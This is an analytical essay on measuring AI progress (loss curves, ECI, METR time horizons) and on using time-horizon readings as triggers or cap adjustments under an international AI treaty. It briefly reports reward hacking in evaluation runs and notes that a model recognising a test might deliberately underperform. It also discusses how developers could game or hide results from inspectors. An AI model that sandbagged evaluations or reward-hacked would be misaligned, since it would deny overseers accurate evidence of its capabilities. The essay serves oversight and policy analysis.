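A developer knows a model's pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, well before anyone can measure the finished model's horizon. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026 in response to OpenAI's.

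OpenAI released the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own projects. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power could take effect within a few months. The earlier part of the curve fits this account, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the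 curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). If those are ECI points, the gap corresponds to more than four doublings of METR's horizon, at the usual rate of about five points per doubling. Anyone tracking only OpenAI's loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and early 2025, when horizon growth sped up.

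In 2026 the measures diverged in the opposite direction. Loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. The steep part of the loss curve includes public models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so late releases can't fully explain the missing break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's suggested explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas agents write thousands of tokens to finish a task. A model could get much better at single predictions without improving as much at long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's jump on questions answered without written reasoning fits this explanation, which METR presents as a hypothesis.

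Loss therefore gives the developer an earlier signal than the horizon does, but an unreliable one. It gave no warning of the first speed-up, and the break in the loss trend hasn't yet been followed by a second speed-up in public benchmarks. Outsiders also got the data nine months late. Loss is hard to compare between companies because it depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens.

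### The ECI and direct measures of research

Epoch AI can calculate the ECI for any model with enough public benchmark scores, including models that METR doesn't test. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't use extended reasoning. The ECI and METR's horizons both show a speed-up in 2024, but both depend on the kind of benchmarks developers train for, so neither independently confirms the other. An index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on.

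Like the time horizon, the ECI gives only a late warning of faster research. In a July note, METR (2026) called acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric" for AI's contribution to research, because it appears only once a finished model has the new abilities. Measuring the research itself could give an earlier signal.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that AI currently speeds up research labour about 10 times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version. Capability grows through more compute and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress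 rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimate is higher because new ideas also become harder to find.

By this reasoning, researchers' labour would speed up much more than overall progress, so the labour speed-up should be easier to detect. But the estimate is very sensitive to its starting point. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of what METR considered plausible, the same calculation implies that labour is a little over twice as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

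The existing measurements of labour are poor. In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic staff reported an average speed-up of about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and recommended that the company report more leading indicators. Lines of code are also a poor measure. Anthropic reported that Mythos increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold, but nobody knows how much more research that represents.

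METR proposed the "expenditure horizon" as a more objective measure in a July note. Researchers give an agent a problem that people are still working on and track how much it improves the result per dollar spent. Agents do better than people on small budgets but run out of ideas sooner. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up.

METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but after more than $10,000 of spending, their estimated horizons were at most about $3,000.

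METR concluded from a July test that agents working alone were not dramatically speeding up progress on NanoGPT. Less than four months later, it estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. The two results are compatible because the test left out people working with AI, and METR thinks most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from them. An expenditure horizon for people assisted by AI would be a better early signal, but measuring it would require an experiment with researchers working with and without AI.

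Revenue is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even if neither company grew any faster.

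### What AI researchers expect to see

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In four interviews, researchers brought up task horizons as a key metric for the automation of AI research. They described a path from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than 40 hours that AI would complete alone. The longest public horizons are now close to 40 hours, but on checkable tasks rather than research projects.

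Seventeen of the researchers described a progression in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more of the research. If they are right, time horizons on software tasks should rise before research is automated. However, one researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would already be almost as good at machine learning research, in which case the warning might be short.

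Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected internal use thought companies would want to deny competitors the benefit and save scarce compute for their own research. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that companies have to release their best products to show investors growing revenue. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these proportions may not represent the field. But if companies keep these models internal, measurements of public models will show the change only after it has begun, however quickly METR publishes them.

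## Whether a time horizon could trigger a halt under a treaty

A time horizon could reasonably trigger inspections or a short pause under a treaty. It would be a poor sole trigger for a long halt, because the uncertainty in a single reading can exceed nine months of growth and developers can influence the result. Compute caps are easier to verify but limit capability less as algorithms improve, so horizon readings may be most useful for deciding when to tighten a cap.

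### Precedents

The closest precedent for a horizon limit is METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR asked whether the models OpenAI might build over the next six months could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could obtain and defend the resources to run independently of people. It measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then estimated how long the horizons of OpenAI's models could be by April 2026.

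METR resampled its data many times. In each sample, it estimated the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models over the past few years, then extended the trend forward. It started the trend 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. In the worst case, which only 2.5% of the samples exceeded, the horizon was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of this calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for either danger.

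The two main reasons were that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation of engineering. Engineers who review all of an AI's code can't become ten times faster if reviewing it takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves.

Horizons soon passed both figures. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours. METR's forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and the task suite has since changed, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong. But a treaty would need a forecast that covered every developer.

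METR considered a time horizon of 20 hours safe but didn't say where danger begins. A reading of 27 hours is above that level, so the earlier reassurance no longer applies, but the reading doesn't show that models are dangerous. In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low.

In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5, METR concluded that "incremental" development was unlikely to create these dangers, and defined incremental as an improvement no bigger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later said that such forecasts should ideally refer to inputs, such as months of work or increases in compute, because a definition based on the resulting ability is circular. A treaty that permitted "incremental" improvements would have the same problem.

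Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the pace of progress, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as the point where AI-assisted research doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, 2026, it told them that it had done so, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the investor statement concerns the company's research as a whole.

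A threshold based on expected progress gives earlier warning, but it would be hard to use between rival states, which can't inspect each other's expectations. Observed progress is easier to inspect but can still be disputed when it is close to the limit. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was 1.9, just below the threshold of 2, and the interval around it included values on both sides of the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up below 2 in August, but Brinsa reports that the document's private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Under a treaty, whether a company had to stop could depend on whether its speed-up was described as below 2 or as roughly 2.

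Companies may also be unwilling to halt unilaterally when a threshold is crossed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If other companies take the same position, a threshold will lead to a halt only under an agreement that binds them all.

### What the treaty would have to specify

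A ban on "models with a 50-hour time horizon" would be too vague to enforce because a model's horizon depends heavily on the rules of the test, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows.

| Rule | Horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, 50% success | 2 h 42 min |
| OpenAI's own Codex scaffold (preliminary, on slightly different tasks) | under 1 h |
| Excluding seven tasks with apparent faults | 3 h 28 min |
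| Counting reward hacks as successes | about 3 h 50 min |
| Excluding the faulty tasks and counting reward hacks | about 5 h 15 min |
| METR's standard method, 80% success | about 30 min |

Even at a 50% success rate, the longest horizon is more than five times the shortest. METR disqualified only 14 of 385 runs for reward hacking. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the success rate, the scoring rules and who decides whether a run was cheating.

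The treaty would also have to name a task suite with tasks long enough to measure horizons up to the treaty's limit. To find the longest horizon its original suite could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. If a treaty had used that suite with a limit of 50 hours, a model could have become far more capable without reaching the limit.

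Task suites become less useful over time, so the treaty would need a procedure for replacing them. Testers could run several older models on both the old and new suites, then adjust the limit by the average change in measured time horizon. Without this adjustment, a state could gain or lose months of permitted development because of which tasks were chosen.

The scaffold and the token budget matter because a developer could submit a strong model with weak tools. A sensible rule would let each side propose scaffolds, with the best result counting. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. A treaty could require testers to keep raising the budget until extra tokens stop helping, instead of setting a fixed number that would soon be outdated.

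Treaty inspectors would need to know whether the limit applied to unfinished versions of a model, to models that a company used only internally, or only to released products. Testers may not know at first which version is final. METR received one version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day, it said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.

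Testing during training would give the earliest warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that would allow such tests. MIRI's *Summary* describes inspectors who monitor large training runs, can request data about the model at set points, and can pause a run if the results alarm them.

Finally, the treaty has to define what the halt covers. If the developer only stopped the training run, it would still have the model that triggered the halt and could use it for research. The parties might also want to restrict the model's internal use, secure its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and stop similar runs elsewhere. They would need to agree in advance on what evidence would let work restart. Otherwise, a state that expected to lose from the halt would have reason to dispute every time-horizon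 measurement.

### When the trigger would have to fire

Halting takes time, and horizons keep growing until it is complete. The trigger must therefore be lower than the horizon the parties want to avoid:

trigger = H × 2^(−D/T)

H is the horizon to avoid, D is the total delay from a model reaching the trigger to the halt taking effect, and T is the doubling time.

Suppose the parties want to stop before horizons reach 167 hours, or one working month. That is about 2.6 doublings from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach that length in about 9.5 months, in early September 2027. At the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated for the whole period since 2019, it would take about 18 months.

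At the current pace of growth, the trigger has to be a time horizon of about 53 hours if testing, arguing and stopping together take six months. Models would reach that horizon in about three and a half months, in early March 2027. The next table shows how the trigger changes with the delay and the doubling time. The column with the shortest doubling time covers the possibility that AI's help with research halves the current doubling time.

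| Total delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 124 hours | 94 hours | 53 hours |
| 6 months | 92 hours | 53 hours | 17 hours |
| 9 months | 68 hours | 30 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 months | 51 hours | 17 hours | under 2 hours |

Current models have already passed every trigger in the table below 27 hours. With a 12-month delay, for example, the parties would have had to start halting before now to stay under 167 hours, even at the current pace of growth. At that pace, cutting the delay from nine months to three would triple the permissible trigger, so a quick procedure would allow much more development before a halt.

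The parties control some of the delay. MIRI's draft gives states five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, and lets the head of its technical body change key thresholds for up to thirty days without the governing council's approval. But the council, initially the United States and China, decides by unanimous consent. If either country could prolong a dispute over a time-horizon measurement, the delay might exceed six months.

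The choice of 167 hours is also arbitrary, because nobody knows which horizon would let AI do most AI research. If the dangerous level were 2,000 hours, a working year, the trigger for a six-month delay would be 630 hours. If it were 80 hours, the trigger would be about 25 hours, and the best public models would already be past it. The parties would have to choose a level to avoid by some other means before they could calculate when to act.

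Measurement error is large compared with these delays. The range for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, covers about 9.7 months of growth.

A treaty with a 53-hour trigger would have to specify whether the trigger applies to the main estimate of a model's time horizon or to the upper or lower end of its range. If it applied to the upper end, Mythos Preview would have triggered a halt in March 2026. If it applied to the lower end, and future ranges had the same proportions, no halt would be triggered until the main estimate reached about 100 hours. By the time a six-month halt took effect, horizons could be above 300 hours. Compared with the main estimate, the upper end would trigger the halt about 6.4 months earlier and the lower end about 3.3 months later.

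### False alarms and late alarms

The parties can reduce the risk of a late alarm by lowering the trigger, but this causes more false alarms. The table below estimates the trade-off, assuming that a reading's error is as large as the Mythos range suggests and equally likely in either direction on a logarithmic scale.

| True horizon | Chance that a reading exceeds 53 hours | Chance that it exceeds 29 hours |
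|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | under 1% | 8% |
| 27 hours | 8% | 44% |
| 53 hours | 50% | 90% |
| 100 hours | 91% | over 99% |

With the trigger at 53 hours, a model whose true horizon is 53 hours has a 50% chance of setting it off. Raising that chance to 90% would require lowering the trigger to about 29 hours. But then a model with a true horizon of 27 hours, about half the level the parties care about, would set it off 44% of the time.

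Testing more models on the same suite doesn't solve this, because the errors in their measured horizons are correlated. If the suite makes every horizon look half as long as it is, the alarm will come 3.6 months late, however many models the inspectors test.

A second suite of unrelated tasks would reduce false alarms. Suppose a model that measured above 29 hours on the first suite were then tested on the second, and a halt required both readings to exceed 29 hours. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate for a 27-hour model would fall from 44% to about 19%. The chance of catching a 53-hour model would also fall, from 90% to about 80%. Different people would have to write the second suite, since those who misjudge the length of one set of tasks might misjudge another in the same way.

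The parties could also define the trigger relative to a reference model. A 53-hour trigger is roughly twice the 27-hour horizon of the best public model in November 2026. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler calculated for unusually fast or slow baseliners equals about 4.3 months of growth in the horizon. If testers ran the reference model and the new model on the same tasks, this error would multiply both horizons and cancel out of the ratio, but errors that affect only the longest tasks would remain.

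A trigger based on the doubling time would avoid most of this error, but estimating one requires data from several models released over many months. Such a trigger would probably also have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is the kind that worries treaty supporters most.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after one. A long halt would cost companies a great deal, and a state could leave the treaty if the reading turned out to be wrong. But a late alarm might be impossible to correct. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) favour strict limits for this reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full version of MIRI's proposal. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting a limit too high would be far worse than too low.

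Even someone who thinks extinction is much less likely can accept early triggers for mild responses. A measured horizon of 29 hours could lead to on-site inspections and a second test, and a confirmed horizon of 53 hours to a one-month pause. Horizons grow by about 21% a month at the current pace, so an unnecessary pause would set developers back only slightly. A longer halt would need stronger evidence, and the pause would provide time to collect it.

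### Whether rival states could trust a reading

Companies currently benefit when their models have long time horizons, but under a treaty limit, a company close to the trigger would want a short one. The usual worry about METR's measure is that developers will train on similar tasks. Under a treaty, a developer could instead avoid training on the tested topics to stay below the limit, and a state whose model had exceeded it could blame the result on accidental overlap with the training data.

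*How to game the METR plot* suggests how a company might avoid triggering a halt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The essay attributes this to the model's score of zero on tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. There were only six of these tasks, mostly hacking contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in hacking. If so, a safety precaution in one field lowered the model's overall horizon. A company could deliberately do the same with a model that remained strong at AI research.

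Small changes in scores also produce large changes in horizons. According to a commenter on the essay, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% across METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and o3 scored 66%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's. On a suite of 170 tasks, five percentage points is eight or nine tasks. A developer that knew which topics the suite covered would need to influence only a few results to double its model's measured horizon.

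Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is the best example of a reading that two states could argue about. When METR removed the 34 publicly described tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, the model's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 5 or 10%, and some rose.

METR traced almost all of the difference to RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on a task that involved training a small chatbot, which Opus 4.5 had never done successfully. On three other tasks, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also noted that Opus 4.6 is generally good at problems like these, where an agent repeatedly improves a measurable result. It concluded that the drop probably shows how strongly a few tasks can affect a horizon.

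That explanation is plausible, but it depends partly on a company's word. If a treaty had set the limit at 10 hours, Opus 4.6 would have exceeded it only if the public tasks were counted. An American government might have argued for leaving those tasks out, and a Chinese one for including them. The treaty should therefore use only private tasks, even though having fewer results widens the range of error.

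Private tasks create a different difficulty, because both states must accept a test that neither can fully inspect. If American testers wrote the tasks, China could suspect that they had chosen ones on which Chinese models do unusually well. If both governments read the tasks beforehand, either could pass them to its developers. Each side could instead write half the suite and publish a digital fingerprint of its tasks before testing, which would prove that it didn't change them afterwards. Each side could see the other's tasks once the tests were over.

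The tasks would have to run on computers that the developer couldn't monitor, because testers can't safely reuse a task once it has leaked. METR already requires companies that host open models to retain no data from its private tasks, but a state might not believe a rival's promise to do the same. Timing people on new month-long tasks after every test would be too slow, so states would probably have to accept estimated task lengths, which they could also dispute.

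A model that recognises a test might also deliberately underperform, and testers have no reliable way to rule this out.

Existing access arrangements fall well short of what a treaty would need. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve its report. The teams were supposed to check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances, without independently verifying them, that the company had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities and had shared any tools known to improve them greatly.

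METR had more access for its assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and that METR accepted free tokens but no payment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them. A rival government would be unlikely to stop its own companies without seeing more of the evidence. Treaty inspectors would need to show it to both governments while keeping it from competing developers.

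The simplest way to evade a horizon limit is to hide the model. METR publishes readings only for public models and warns against treating them as a complete record of the most capable ones. Its 60-day allowance for internal use before release corresponds to horizon growth of about 46% at the current pace, and a company could keep a model secret for much longer. A capability test can't reveal a model that nobody submits, so inspectors would have to look for large training runs. A horizon trigger therefore needs some chip monitoring even if the treaty doesn't cap compute.

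### Fixed limits on compute

MIRI's proposal bases the treaty on that monitoring. Its draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also bans post-training (further training after pretraining) above 10^23 FLOP. These limits would stop the kind of training that leading companies already do. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed maximum. Even DeepSeek-R1, a comparatively cheap Chinese model, used about 4 × 10^24.

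Countries would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster would take two weeks to reach the monitored level and four years to reach the banned level. A developer could therefore train a small model in secret, but would need many more chips to reach the banned level within a reasonable time.

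This arrangement has advantages over a horizon trigger. Chips are expensive physical objects that come from a few factories, and inspectors can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. Nobody has to agree on how long a person would need for a task. There is also no equivalent of the 8.5-to-55-hour range, although inspectors could misjudge how a developer used its chips.

Supporters of compute limits can argue that any capability trigger comes too late. Evaluators can measure a model's time horizon only after a developer has built it, and by then somebody could already have copied it or used it to train a better one. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can do AI research, because they think a feedback loop could then lead to far more capable systems within months or a few years. A trigger also gives each state a reason to develop as fast as possible up to the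 limit, so the parties would have to halt when their models were most valuable and a small lead mattered most.

This is a strong argument against setting the trigger close to the dangerous level. It is weaker against an early trigger with a modest response, because a reading of 29 hours could bring inspectors in well before the horizon reached a working month. But an early trigger helps only if governments act on it. If they treated the first readings as formalities, the treaty would give them no more time than the public trend already does.

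Relying only on compute also has a weakness, because compute doesn't measure what a model can do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data will make models trained at their limit more capable over time, perhaps much more. If the compute needed to reach a given horizon falls almost threefold each year, as roughly estimated earlier, a run at the 10^24 limit could match DeepSeek-R1 about 16 months after that model's release. Inspectors who watched only compute could also have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR doesn't attribute to faster growth in training compute.

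To address this, MIRI's draft treaty would also control or ban research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training spread across many locations, while permitting narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A useful algorithmic idea may fit in a short document, and researchers can test some ideas on small computers. Finding banned research is therefore much harder than counting chips, and this part of the proposal is probably the most likely to fail unnoticed.

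The drawbacks of compute limits would also begin immediately. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI and the American lead, and that it would hurt companies and financial markets. They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for it. A horizon trigger has very few drawbacks until a model reaches it, so people who disagree about how close danger is could accept the same trigger, including those who expect it never to fire.

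### An expert panel

Another option is to let people make the final decision. In one proposal for governing a possible AI-driven surge in technological development, a panel of leading experts would decide when the surge had begun. AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics would guide the panel but not bind it. The United States would commit in advance to pausing for one month once the panel decided that the surge had begun, and would use the month to negotiate rules with other countries. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to the negotiations.

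A panel can use information that a fixed formula leaves out. Its members could discount Opus 4.6's success on public tasks, or notice that a company's researchers had started delegating whole projects to AI. Developers would find it harder to manipulate a decision based on many kinds of evidence than one based on a few dozen long tasks. The panel could also act on expected progress, as Anthropic did in November.

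But governments would choose the experts, and each would have reason to pick people who shared its interests. Experts can also disagree without political pressure. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the Anthropic assessment judged that the company's progress had about doubled, so even a small team with the same evidence was not unanimous. A treaty panel might declare an emergency that didn't exist, or keep asking for better data until it was too late.

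Requiring only a one-month pause makes these mistakes less harmful, but the pause would also achieve less. At the current pace of progress, it would delay a given horizon by a month at most, and developers could use the time to improve their plans. Its value would depend on the negotiations producing a longer agreement. Horizon readings could help if a confirmed reading above 53 hours required the expert panel to meet, decide within two weeks whether to order the pause, and publish its reasons. A state that wanted to delay the response would then have to persuade the panel and could not simply refuse to call a meeting.

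### Adjusting a compute cap

A combined treaty could enforce a compute cap and use horizon readings to tighten it. MIRI's draft already allows something similar, since its technical body would test new models in order to update the training limits. With a target horizon h* and a measured horizon h, a simple rule would be:

new cap = old cap × (h*/h)^(1/e)

The number e describes how strongly horizons respond to compute. If doubling the compute doubles the horizon, e is 1. Suppose the target is 20 hours and the best model trained under the cap reaches 30 hours. If e is 1, the new cap would be two-thirds of the old one. If e is 0.5, the cap would have to fall to 44% of its old level.

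On the earlier rough estimate of algorithmic progress, horizons under a constant cap would grow about 1.7-fold every six months. If e is 1, regulators would need to cut the cap by about 40% at each half-yearly review to keep horizons level. After two years, developers could use only about an eighth of the original compute. Governments that accepted the first cap might resist further cuts, especially if companies had already bought the chips.

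Measurement errors would do less damage under this rule than under an all-or-nothing trigger. With a target of 16 hours, a mistaken reading of 55 hours would cut the cap to 29% of its old level, and the next review could reverse most of the mistake. The parties could also agree to make only half of the indicated change each time, measured on a logarithmic scale, which in this example would cut the cap to 54% instead. However, the cap would then adjust more slowly when the reading is correct.

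Developers would know exactly how much compute they could use, and a high reading would not mean that anyone had broken the treaty. Readings could also help enforce the research ban. If time horizons kept getting longer for models trained with the same amount of compute, inspectors would know that algorithms or data were still improving and could look for the source. Without such tests, they might not discover the improvement until developers deployed the models.

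A tighter cap wouldn't affect models that already exist, and their horizons might still rise with better scaffolds or more tokens. Inspectors would therefore have to retest old models regularly, and the treaty might need limits on how developers run them. MIRI's proposal preserves access to current AI applications, which MIRI considers safe, but that judgement could become outdated as people learn to get more out of the same models.

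The parties must also decide what happens when they disagree about a time horizon measurement. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could veto a change to the cap, so the country with the most to lose from a cut could block it. The treaty could instead make the cut automatic unless both countries voted to cancel it. Neither could then keep the higher cap by disputing the test. A country that strongly objected could still withdraw, which the draft allows on twelve months' notice. At the current doubling time, horizons would grow about tenfold in that period if the country ignored the cap.
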